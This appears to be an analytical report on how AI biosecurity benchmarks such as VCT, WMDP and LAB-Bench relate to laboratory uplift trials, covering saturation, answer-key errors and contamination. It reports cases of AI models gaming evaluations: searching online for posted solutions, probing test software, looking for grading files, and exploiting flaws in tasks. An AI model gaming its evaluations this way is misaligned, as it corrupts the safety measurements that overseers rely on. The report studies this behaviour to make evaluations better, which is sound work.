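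Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having made the right choice. Rodriguez and her colleagues found that many of the 56 had ordered several items, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. They recounted by what each person used in the last attempt:

| People in the group with models | Number |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
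| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Only 29 people therefore reached the hands-on step with a plan that could have worked. In the original count, 12 of 56 people succeeded at that step, or 21%, which made physical skill look like the main obstacle. Among the 29 with workable plans, the success rate was 41%.

A rough calculation shows how much the bad plans may have lowered the success rate. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That is 32% of the group, almost 1.8 times the 18% who succeeded in the group without models. This estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who got the plan right may have been more careful than the others, and Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as the highest the rate could be.

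Wrong advice explains only part of the trial's null result. The 76 people without models faced the same decision, and 14 of them completed the task, so people could find a workable plan on the internet. The models gave no advantage at this step, where they should have helped. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed, so a lack of laboratory skill or of time to practise remained a serious obstacle.

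Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. SecureBio helped build VCT and has a stake in whether tests like it predict anything, but the recount is based on what participants wrote in their notebooks. The prediction about newer models is less certain, because it assumes that beginners would understand the better advice and follow it.

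### Expert scores and beginners' results

The trial participants could use o3, which had outscored nearly all the virologists who took VCT. Several explanations could reconcile that score with the trial's results.

The trial's DNA task was general molecular biology, which VCT leaves out. Even a virologist who excels at diagnosing sick cell cultures might give poor advice on assembling DNA. But this mismatch between test and task can't be the whole explanation, because Hong and colleagues also chose the models using scores from LAB-Bench's Cloning Scenarios, which are closer to what the participants had to do.

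The quality of the questions probably mattered as well. Specialists write VCT's questions and include the details needed to answer them, while a beginner may unknowingly leave out a crucial one. VCT also gives the model one question at a time, but a laboratory project needs a long run of correct decisions. If a project has ten decisions and the advice on each is right 90% of the time, the user will get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), unless they notice the errors.

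Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio have since argued, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), that people rely too much on beginners' lack of tacit knowledge as a protection, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. The trial supports them on one point. Researchers had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a mentor, yet 55% of the participants with only the internet succeeded. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, even though the laboratory had been equipped for them. Beginners seem to pick up individual skills more easily than sceptics assumed, but combining those skills remains hard, at least within eight weeks.

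### Large gains at the computer

Models help beginners a great deal when the work is answering questions rather than handling cells. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Scale AI and SecureBio on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Some participants could use several models from the same period as those in the Active Site trial, while others could use only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

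Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times "more accurate", which slightly overstates the effect, because accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase.

| Test | Beginners, internet only | Beginners with models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
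| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Not given here | 25.3% | 32.5% |

Beginners using models beat virologists on VCT, but the models could already do that alone, and a beginner could copy their answers. On several tests, beginners using models scored lower than the models did alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of the people using models.

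That test is also the only one in the table on which beginners with models scored below the experts, and its subject is closest to the DNA task that the Active Site participants found so hard. One match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that testing beginners who are using a model, in a relevant subject, might predict laboratory results better than the model's own score.

Only ten people, none with a scientific background, took the study's written tests, although each answered many questions. On one long virology task, people with models scored 53.4% and people without them 58.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues think models gave no advantage here because both groups had been given the key research paper and didn't have to find it. Participants were overconfident. When people with models said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, which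 would be a serious problem for anyone acting on the answer.

Peppin and colleagues reviewed four earlier trials of written attack plans, which had found less of a gain from AI. The first, from 2023, reported that chatbots could help students with no scientific training, but it had no comparison group that used only the internet. RAND's trial with 45 people and OpenAI's with 100 both included such a group, and neither found a statistically significant gain. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but gave too little detail to judge the result. The models in these trials were much weaker than those of 2025, so the results don't conflict with the study by Zhang and colleagues.

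Trials of models whose developers published no risk finding are especially rare. Reflection AI ran one in 2026, before releasing Beam, that compared Beam with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Twenty people wrote plans for reconstructing a virus but did no laboratory work. The difference between the models was not statistically significant, and one participant's unusual result strongly affected the averages. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers "material" uplift to novices, but the trial was too small to support such a strong conclusion, since a study of this size would miss most real effects. An official assessing Kimi K3 should treat the trial as almost no evidence either way.

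### Forecasts based on a test score

Some researchers have tried to connect VCT directly to the probability of a catastrophe. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on VCT by early 2026.

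Most of the experts didn't expect that to happen until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecasts then implied that the annual risk had increased fivefold.

There are good reasons not to take these forecasts literally. The same experts gave a median forecast of 1.25% for a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. That is slightly lower than their forecast for a good VCT score, though enabling non-experts to do this would be far more direct evidence of danger than a written test. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because a VCT result might also imply help for trained people, but they suggest that the experts did not distinguish finely between a good score and a demonstrated ability.

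In a second survey by the institute, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the Active Site results. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. Virologists were the least accurate, with forecasts of 30% and 40%, although there were only 17 of them.

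The people in this survey also estimated the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, using a slightly broader definition that counted economic damage. Their median was 0.3%, the same as the first survey's baseline, even though o3 had by then met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. The two surveys asked different people, so no one had necessarily changed their mind. But if a VCT score implied a fivefold increase, a group that knew of o3 might have been expected to give a higher estimate.

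After they learned the trial results, the median fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues then asked them to imagine a repeat in which 25% of people with models succeeded and only 5% of those without, and the median forecast was 0.7%, roughly double the earlier level. So a hypothetical fivefold gain in laboratory success raised these forecasts less than a VCT score had raised the first group's. The 1.5% figure is best treated as what experts feared before anyone had tested how well such scores carry over to a laboratory.

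### Are the tests worth having?

Peppin and colleagues argued in 2024 that policymakers should not rely on assessments that lack theoretical validity or rigorous methods. Access to information is only an early stage of an attack, and they knew of no empirical study that connected it with the later stages. They wanted researchers to analyse the whole chain, including materials, skills and facilities. They also concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. The Active Site trial supports their criticism, but it can't support the same conclusion about the models of 2026. Some of them worked at Cohere and Mistral, which build language models and would benefit from lighter testing, but that doesn't affect whether their argument is sound.

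SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* replies that tests are one of four tiers of evidence. From weakest to strongest, the tiers are theoretical arguments, tests, trials with people in real laboratories, and actual attacks or near misses, which come too late. SecureBio values tests because they are cheap to repeat and can help rule out risk. It argues that people who dismiss all tests are demanding a standard of evidence that nobody can meet as fast as companies release models.

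The difference in cost is smaller than this suggests. METR (2026), one of whose researchers co-wrote the Active Site study, puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The main advantage of a test is that anyone can run it on a new model within days. The trial took eight weeks, during which four major models came out. METR considers the shortage of people who can run such trials a bigger obstacle than money.

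*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review that falls between these positions. Turner, who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, focuses on the gap between a test score and an estimate of real risk, and on the work still needed to close it. RAND's *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is similarly careful. It finds that models' recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks". Laboratory trials would have to confirm that relevance.

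### Deriving the questions from the threat

Another response is to write better tests. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks, recommends that a test's tasks match individual steps on a path to harm, so that evaluators can estimate a model's chance of completing the whole path.

The Biothreat Benchmark project, run by two American consultancies, has gone furthest in this direction. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,010 open-ended questions about bacterial threats. The team divided a model of how an attack would unfold into nine categories, including acquisition, delivery and keeping the operation secret, which the better-known tests mostly ignore. They kept a question only if a person using ordinary web search could not easily answer it, so that a good answer would be a sign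 of uplift.

In a pilot, 15 experts graded the answers of an unnamed open model, which refused only about 8% of the questions. The answers averaged 7.3 out of 10 for accuracy but 4.8 for completeness, and the experts rated most of them as fairly safe to publish. Only 10% of the answers were accurate, complete and hazardous enough to pass the lower of two danger thresholds, and 1% passed the higher one. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the risk was relatively low.

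The difference between accuracy and completeness matters because beginners are the least able to fill in what is missing. A multiple-choice test can't show this difference. Some of the pilot's other numbers need caution. On a looser measure, 47.6% of answers were worrying overall, but the share was above 75% in each of the nine categories. An overall share can't be lower than all of its parts, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

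The project does better at coverage than at predicting how much help an attacker would get. Nobody tried to act on the answers, so experts had to judge how much they would help. Virologists overestimated what beginners would achieve in the Active Site trial, so expert judgement is an uncertain substitute for watching people try. Outsiders also can't apply the pilot's result to any particular model, because the team withheld the model's name for safety reasons.

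### A study that would measure the link

The Active Site trial compared people who had a whole collection of models with people who had none. It could show whether AI helped, but not whether a higher-scoring model helped more. To learn that, researchers would have to assign each participant at random to one particular model, use models with a wide range of scores, and include a group with only the internet. They could then estimate

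log odds of success = *a* + *b* × score

where *b* shows how much the odds of success change with each extra point on the test. If *b* were close to zero, the score would be useless for predicting uplift, however well it ranked the models.

The study would need more than two or three models, because a line can fit so few points by accident. At least two of the models should have about the same general ability but differ widely in biology, for example because a developer had removed hazardous material from one model's training data. Otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether the biology score predicted success or merely followed general ability. Open-weight models would suit the study because researchers could keep the same version throughout and remove its refusals.

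The main difficulty is the number of participants needed. A comparison of one model with the internet alone would need about 240 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 7% to 15%. Comparing four models with an internet-only group would take about 1,200 people, almost eight times as many as Active Site recruited. Counting the steps each person completed, instead of only who finished, would reduce the number considerably, because most people complete some steps but very few complete them all.

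A cheaper method would use existing records to look for what SecureBio calls "correlates of uplift", by analogy with the blood measurements that vaccine researchers use to estimate protection without waiting for people to fall ill. Researchers could take the points where participants in the 2025 trial received wrong advice, put the same questions to newer models, and see which test scores best predict correct answers. Rodriguez and colleagues have done the first part. The method can't fully replace a trial, because a person who received a better answer would have asked different questions afterwards.

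METR proposes a new trial about every six months, with quick tests of each model in between. It says this would work only if a developer can reverse its decision, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a model that turns out to be more helpful than expected. A developer can't take back open weights after releasing them, so the trial of an open-weight model would have to come before release.

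## Saturation and what a test near its ceiling still shows

As models improve in general, more of them pass any fixed mark on a test, until an evaluator can learn almost nothing from a good score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a test saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the test allows in practice. If the scores are just as close but well below that limit, the test has only stagnated.

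The comparison normally covers the top five models. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach. It sorts tests by a saturation index, from "very low" (below 0.01) to "very high" (0.9 or more), so a test can be partly saturated.

### Where the ceiling is

Some answer keys contain mistakes, so a model that answers every question correctly can still score below 100%. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports errors in more than 20% of the college chemistry questions in MMLU, the general academic exam, and in 57% of the virology questions that reviewers examined. The key was wrong for 33% of the virology questions, so someone who answered all of them correctly would have scored at most 67%. Across the whole exam, an estimated 6.5% of questions contained errors.

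People who call a hazard test saturated often mean that models have passed the expert baseline, which may be far from either end of the test's range. For WMDP chemistry, the baseline of 43.3% comes from two experts who worked without reference materials. All 18 models that Shanghai AI Laboratory tested in July 2025 beat it, including Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 53.2%. On LAB-Bench's protocol questions, by contrast, experts score 79%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 matched that only in April 2026.

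### A flat line in WMDP chemistry

The best open-weight models seem not to have improved on WMDP chemistry in 16 months. In July 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reported scores of 79.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model, and 78.9% for DeepSeek R1. In November 2026, Reflection AI reported 78.2% for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and 77% for Moonshot's Kimi K3. One possible explanation is that the highest achievable score is about 79%.

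Other results on the same 408 questions contradict this. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported 83% for the version of Grok 4 that xAI sells to developers and 85% for the version on its website. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported 90%.

| Date | Evaluator | Model | Score | Could the model reason first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.4% | Yes |
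| July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | DeepSeek R1 | 78.9% | Yes |
| August 2025 | xAI | Grok 4 | 83–85% | Not stated |
| April 2026 | xAI | Grok 4.20 | 90% | Not stated |
| November 2026 | Reflection AI | GLM-5.3 | 78.2% | No |
| November 2026 | Reflection AI | Kimi K3 | 77.0% | No |

Faulty answer keys therefore can't explain why the other models stopped at 79%. Unless Grok had memorised the answers, including the wrong ones, no more than about 10% of the keys (41 questions) can be wrong. Li and colleagues had at least two experts check each question, so WMDP's error rate is unlikely to be as high as that of MMLU's virology section.

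Differences in procedure are a better explanation. Shanghai AI Laboratory let the models write out their answers, with no length limit for reasoning models, while Reflection AI's letter-probability method left no room for reasoning. The Laboratory also tested a few models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 54.7% to 61.8%, its larger Qwen3-32B from 60.3% to 67.2%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 72.3% to 75.3%. If GLM-5.3 gained the same three to seven points, it would score between 81% and 85%, about the same as Grok 4.

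That is probably only part of the explanation. DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model, scored 77.2% in July 2025, only one point below GLM-5.3. The comparison is a little unfair to GLM-5.3, because V3 could still write a few pages before choosing an answer. But open-weight models may have gained little of this knowledge. Reflection AI, for example, built Beam mainly for coding, reasoning and agentic work, none of which helps much when a model has to choose a multiple-choice answer immediately.

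No model appears in both the 2025 and the 2026 results, so we can't tell how much of the flat trend in scores comes from the test procedure. Anyone could easily check this by scoring DeepSeek R1 with Reflection AI's method, because R1's weights are public.

### Finding the faulty questions

WMDP's questions are public too, so outsiders could look for its real ceiling. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method for finding ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys, and correct answers that an automatic grader rejects because of their format. It measures how closely success on one question correlates with success on the others. Models that do well on the rest of a test usually get a sound question right, so if strong models miss a question that weak ones get right, the key is suspect. Experts then review the 50 most suspicious questions on a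 test by hand.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) finds that mistakes in older tests often reappear in newer ones that reuse their questions. It also warns that when test makers insert errors on purpose, the answer key may credit the answer that fits the maker's rule over a better one. On BioLP-bench or ProtocolQA, a model that noticed a real weakness in the original protocol but missed the planted error would be marked wrong.

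A gap between two models' scores looks larger when the test's ceiling is lower. If the answer key is entirely correct, GLM-5.3 gets 22% of the WMDP chemistry questions wrong and Grok 4.20 gets 10% wrong, about a twofold difference. If the key were wrong on 8% of the questions and both models lost marks on all of them, GLM-5.3's real mistakes would fall to 14% and Grok 4.20's to 2%, a sevenfold difference with the same 12-point gap.

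### How large a gap has to be

Even with perfect keys, a score depends on which questions the authors happened to write. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

and for a score of 78% on 408 questions this is √(0.78 × 0.22/408), or about two percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about four points either way. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives a similar margin, 4.2 points, for Llama 4 Maverick's score of 76.5%.

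Running the test again would not reveal this error, because Reflection AI's method should give GLM-5.3 the same score every time on these 408 questions. A different set of 408 equally hard questions could easily have given 76% or 80%.

When two models both score near 78%, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single score, or 2.9 points, so the gap has to be nearly six points before chance is unlikely to explain it. That threshold is slightly too strict because the models answered the same questions, and only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong affect the comparison. If there were 60 of these, the standard error would be about √60/408, or 1.9 points, and a gap of four points would be enough.

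SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from the company formerly called xAI, provides another small difference. Grok 4.5 scored 87.3% and its successor 85.3%.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Approximate number of questions | Could it easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 | 0.5 | 2 | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 | 1.2 | 5 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and GLM-5.3 (2026) | 1.2 | 5 | Yes |
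| Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 | 2.0 | 8 | Yes |
| Grok 4.20 and Grok 4 | 7 | 29 | No |
| GLM-5.3 and Beam | 15.8 | 64 | No |

WMDP chemistry looks stagnated for the best open-weight models by the definition in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, at least under Reflection AI's method. The top three scores are indistinguishable, but Grok's results suggest that higher scores are possible.

### What Reflection AI infers from Beam's score

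Beam's 62.4% is far enough below the leaders to show a real difference on this test. Reflection AI rates the model's chemical weapons risk as "Limited". Under the company's own framework, "Limited" means that the model doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or add to the threats that comparable open-weight models already pose. The company also considered an outside evaluation and practical barriers to misuse. It concluded that Beam's chemistry knowledge is about the same as other open-weight models' and doesn't go beyond "general, publicly available science".

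Beam's score could hardly have led to a different rating. GLM-5.3 was already available and had scored 78.2%, so even if Beam had matched it, Reflection AI could have argued that Beam added nothing new. By contrast, xAI responded to high scores in 2025 by adding filters against chemical weapons requests, citing Grok 4's "strong chemical knowledge."

Beam's score may also understate what the model knows. Beam tied for third of 13 models on virology questions, where it could reason before answering, but finished 16 points behind the leader in chemistry, where it couldn't. The lack of reasoning could have lowered its chemistry score, or Beam may be weaker in chemistry. Running the chemistry questions again with reasoning would help show which explanation is right.

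### When every model passes

Suppose an evaluator treats the expert baseline on WMDP chemistry as a pass mark. All 18 models in the Shanghai results and all 13 in Reflection AI's would pass. The evaluator can then predict that the next leading model will pass too, so a pass gives no reason to change the estimated probability that the model is dangerous.

Information theory gives an upper limit on what a test can reveal. If a share *q* of models pass, the average information in a pass-or-fail result is

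*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

measured in bits, where one bit is what a fair coin toss reveals. A test that 60% of models pass can provide up to 0.97 bits. One that 98% pass can provide at most 0.14 bits, and some of that may concern things other than danger, such as how well the model follows instructions.

A fail would still be strong evidence that a model isn't dangerous, but leading models no longer fail, so the test can't rule out danger from any of them. Raising the pass mark to 85% would separate the models again, but nobody has shown that models become dangerous at that score, so the new mark would only identify the best performers.

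The test is still useful for detecting unexpectedly low scores. If a new leading model scored 45%, the evaluator would have good reason to suspect that the model had refused many questions, that the test software had failed, or that the developer had removed hazardous material from the training data. For instance, an evaluator could use WMDP-Cyber to check quickly whether Kimi K3.1 Pro lacks the cyber knowledge that Moonshot tried to keep out of its training data.

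### How fast the newer biology tests are filling up

SecureBio set up its public dashboard partly to detect saturation. Leading models have passed the expert baselines, but they still score well below the maximum on all four of its knowledge tests.

| Test | Questions | Expert baseline | Recent high score | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 322 | 22% | About 61%, GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.7 |
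| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 64.7%, GPT-5.5 | 4.8 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 59.3%, Kimi K3 | 3.5 |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 53.2%, GPT-5.5 | 5.1 |

The standard errors are rough calculations from the formula above, and they are much larger than some published margins. For example, SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0% plus or minus 0.3. A margin that small can only cover variation between repeated runs of the same questions, and leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

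VCT scores are rising faster than before. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% a year later, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached about 61% in the autumn of 2026, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). That is a gain of eight points in the first year and nine in the next seven months. At the recent pace, a model would reach 90% in about two years, though errors in the answer key could stop the rise well before then. SecureBio's revised version, VCT-V2, is harder to answer by shortcuts, but GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on it, so it leaves no more room for improvement than the original.

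The trend over 18 months is much clearer than the change from one model to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra scored roughly three points higher on VCT than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that differed only in their safeguards ranged from about 59% to 62%. A company's own figures can differ even more from SecureBio's. SpaceXAI reports 67.4% for Grok 4.6 on VCT, higher than any score on SecureBio's chart. xAI had earlier published scores of 60% and 71% for two versions of Grok 4 on the text questions alone. Evaluators measuring progress should therefore use one organisation's results throughout.

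Scores on the other tests are not rising steadily toward the ceiling. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on the pathogen test but worse on molecular biology and World-Class Biology. The five best open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison all scored between 60% and 61% on the pathogen test. Like WMDP chemistry, the test no longer separates the best of these models, although they still miss about two-fifths of the questions.

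ABC-Bench, SecureBio's test for agents, has a model complete tasks on a computer instead of answering questions. In one task, the agent divides a DNA sequence into pieces that a supplier could make and a laboratory could rejoin. In another, it writes code for a laboratory robot. A third tests whether it can get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders.

The DNA design task is already saturated. Reflection AI gave it to 13 open-weight models, with ten target sequences and three attempts at each. Three models succeeded on every attempt, and 11 solved every target at least once. A program checks the designs, so the highest achievable score is close to 100%. But ten targets are very few, so a model that would fail on a quarter of all possible targets would still have about a 6% chance of solving all ten (0.75¹⁰).

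Scores on the screening task are further from the ceiling. Kimi K3 had the highest average among the open-weight models, 46.2%, while Beam averaged 27.9%. Beam's score rose to 51.6% when Reflection AI counted only its best attempt at each target, which is the more relevant figure for someone who can keep trying.

SecureBio has since introduced an advanced version of the screening task. With their safeguards removed, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.8% on it and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%. In another new test, ReproBAIT, an agent must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers about it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task. Scores can exceed 100% because SecureBio compares the agent's version with published results, which the agent can beat. Because ReproBAIT has no fixed maximum, it should remain informative for longer, but its tasks are further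 from the laboratory problems that a novice would face.

### A warning, or an easy exam

Shanghai AI Laboratory described "widespread saturation" in WMDP scores and warned that current models could make hazardous chemical knowledge easily accessible, which would lower the barriers for attackers. AISI has found that models also outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions and at writing protocols, so their strong performance isn't limited to multiple-choice questions.

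The opposite view is that the tests were too easy, or at least the expert baselines were too low. xAI pointed out that the baselines probably underestimate specialists working on problems they know well. The Laboratory acknowledged that real attackers don't get a list of possible answers. It also noted that GPT-4 had answered 60% to 75% of WMDP correctly, while trials of several models had found no significant uplift over using the internet alone. Models had therefore beaten the chemistry baseline well before anyone could measure a practical benefit.

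The warning is justified if it concerns knowledge. Anyone can now ask a free model a WMDP-style question and probably get a correct answer. But if knowledge had been the main obstacle to an attack, those trials should have found large gains. The high scores are better evidence that one obstacle has shrunk than that an attack has become much easier. An evaluator also should not count the same warning again for GLM-5.3, because DeepSeek R1 had already made this knowledge freely available.

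Organisations can draw opposite conclusions from similar scores. Shanghai AI Laboratory used the expert baseline of 43.3% as part of its early-warning line for chemistry, and most of the models it tested crossed that line. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 scored 85.3% on the same questions and three times the expert baseline on VCT. The company nevertheless placed it below its safety thresholds for hazardous knowledge and inferred "limited actionable uplift" for people who already have training.

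## Contamination, guessable questions and refusals

Shanghai AI Laboratory and SpaceXAI drew opposite conclusions from similar scores, but both conclusions depend on the scores being accurate. A score is too high if the model has memorised some answers or can guess them from the wording of the options, and too low if the model refused questions it could have answered.

| Distortion | Effect on the score | Inference it weakens |
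|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Raises it | Rule-in: a high score shows danger |
| Guessable questions | Raise it | Rule-in |
| Refusals | Lower it | Rule-out: a low score shows safety |

Whether a distortion raises or lowers a score matters because an evaluator can often ignore one that works against the conclusion. If a model answered every question on a public test and still scored badly, leaked answers and lucky guesses can't explain the low score, because they could only have raised it.

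### Memorised answers

Suppose a model can answer a share *p* of a test's questions through its own ability and has memorised the answers to a share *c*. If the memorised questions are a random selection, the model gets all of those right, along with a share *p* of the others:

observed score = *c* + *p*(1 − *c*) = *p* + *c*(1 − *p*)

A model with a true score of 60% that has memorised a quarter of the answers scores 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 70%, because it would otherwise have got 40% of the memorised questions wrong.

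Weak models gain the most from contamination because they have more wrong answers to replace. If a model has memorised a quarter of the answers, a true score of 22% becomes 41.5%, but a true score of 90% becomes only 92.5%. Contamination can therefore make a mediocre model look strong, but it does little to change the ranking of models already near the top.

The formula assumes that memorising one answer doesn't help with any other question, which is doubtful for LAB-Bench. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing models' dangerous capabilities, checked 66 questions from the ProtocolQA part for near-duplicates and found only 28 distinct groups, the largest with 12 questions. A model trained on one question from that group might do better on the other 11.

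The main difficulty is that outsiders rarely know *c*. Jin and colleagues point out that a study can't itself measure whether its questions were in a model's training data. In their test of 75 public multiple-choice questions on cyber attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old OpenAI model, scored 98.7%. The questions may have been too easy, or they may have been in the model's training data, and the score alone can't show which.

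### How the answers get out

Anyone can usually download an open test's file of questions and answers, so a developer that collects training data from the web may collect the file too. Copies are harder to keep out than the original file because people quote questions in papers, forum posts and new datasets. For example, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of models trained without hazardous biology, prints several WMDP questions with their answers. A developer that removed the original file could still train on that paper.

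A model with internet access can also find an answer during the test. CAISI calls this "solution contamination", and it can happen even if the questions are newer than the model. In late 2025, CAISI used an AI tool to search its records of past tests, then checked the suspicious cases by hand. It found that GPT-5 had solved Cybench puzzles three times, and o3 once, using solutions posted online. In another case, agents found an answer accidentally left in a configuration file.

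Cheating of this kind had little effect on CAISI's Cybench results. CAISI estimates that cheating produced a correct solution in at least 0.3% of recorded attempts. Even if GPT-5 had tried each of the 40 puzzles only once, three answers obtained by cheating would have added at most 7.5 points to its score, and it led Kimi K2 Thinking by more than 33 points. But the search for cheating may have missed some cases, and it couldn't detect solutions that a model had memorised in training.

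Newer models also sometimes try to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined did so on its cyber tests, for instance by searching for solutions online or probing the test software. According to The Decoder, the rate ranged from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI reads the transcripts by hand and knows of no successful cheating in its published results. An outsider who looks only at the final score can't check for cheating this way. Asking the model doesn't help much either, because models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

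Some open-weight models also look for the answers during tests. When Reflection AI gave 13 open-weight models biology tasks on a computer, Inkling 1T and Reflection's own model, Beam, searched for files that might contain the grading criteria or expected answers. Neither found anything useful.

Counting undeserved successes can badly distort a result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take humans about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours when METR excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or their scoring.

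### Keeping the answers out

For tests with tools, the simplest remedy is to limit internet access. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI now runs coding tests offline and limits internet access in cyber tests to installing software and visiting approved sites. Real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may look weaker than it is. CAISI allows some access partly because models often used it legitimately, for example to read documentation. The evaluator needs to block published solutions to the test, because attackers wouldn't have one for a real target.

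Test authors can reduce contamination of training data by restricting access to the questions or by putting a long random string of characters in every file. Developers can then filter out any document that contains the string, and outsiders can check whether a model can complete it. If it can, it was almost certainly trained on a marked file. Failure doesn't rule out contamination, because the model may have been trained on a copy without the string.

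New questions are safer, at least for a while. SecureBio gives each version of its tests a release date, which an evaluator can compare with a model's training cutoff. This comparison helps only if the questions themselves are new, because a revised test may keep many of the old ones. OpenAI recommends new or private tasks where possible, and suggests checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it.

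Authors can also publish most of a test and hold back the rest, as FutureHouse did with LAB-Bench. If the two parts are equally hard, the score on the held-back part estimates *p*, and rearranging the formula gives the share memorised:

*c* = (public score − held-back score) / (1 − held-back score)

A model that scored 70% on the public questions and 60% on the held-back ones would have memorised about a quarter of the public ones.

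Contamination can easily go undetected when the held-back set is small. With 400 public questions and 100 held-back ones, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 5.4 points, so a ten-point gap falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. An evaluator could miss contamination even if the model had memorised a quarter of the test.

WMDP withheld 122 biology questions that its team could use to run this check today. It compared two models on the withheld and published questions in 2024, but both models were too old to have trained on the published ones. Repeating the comparison with GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 would test for contamination, although 122 questions would reveal only a severe case.

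### Answering without the question

A model can also do well on WMDP without having seen it, because many of the answers are easy to guess. O'Brien and colleagues gave three open-weight models the four answer options for each of the 1,273 biology questions, but not the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%, at least twice what blind guessing would give.

Contamination can't easily explain this, because the highest score came from Llama 3.3 70B, whose training data reportedly ended in December 2023, about three months before WMDP's release. The options themselves must contain clues. One is length, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%.

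All three models got the same 405 questions right from the options alone, which is 32% of the test. If they had guessed at random and independently, all three would have been right on only about 20 of the same questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a cleaner test. They then used both versions to assess small models they had trained themselves, one on ordinary data and others on data with text related to biological threats filtered out.

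| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable questions | The 868 cleaned questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training data | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
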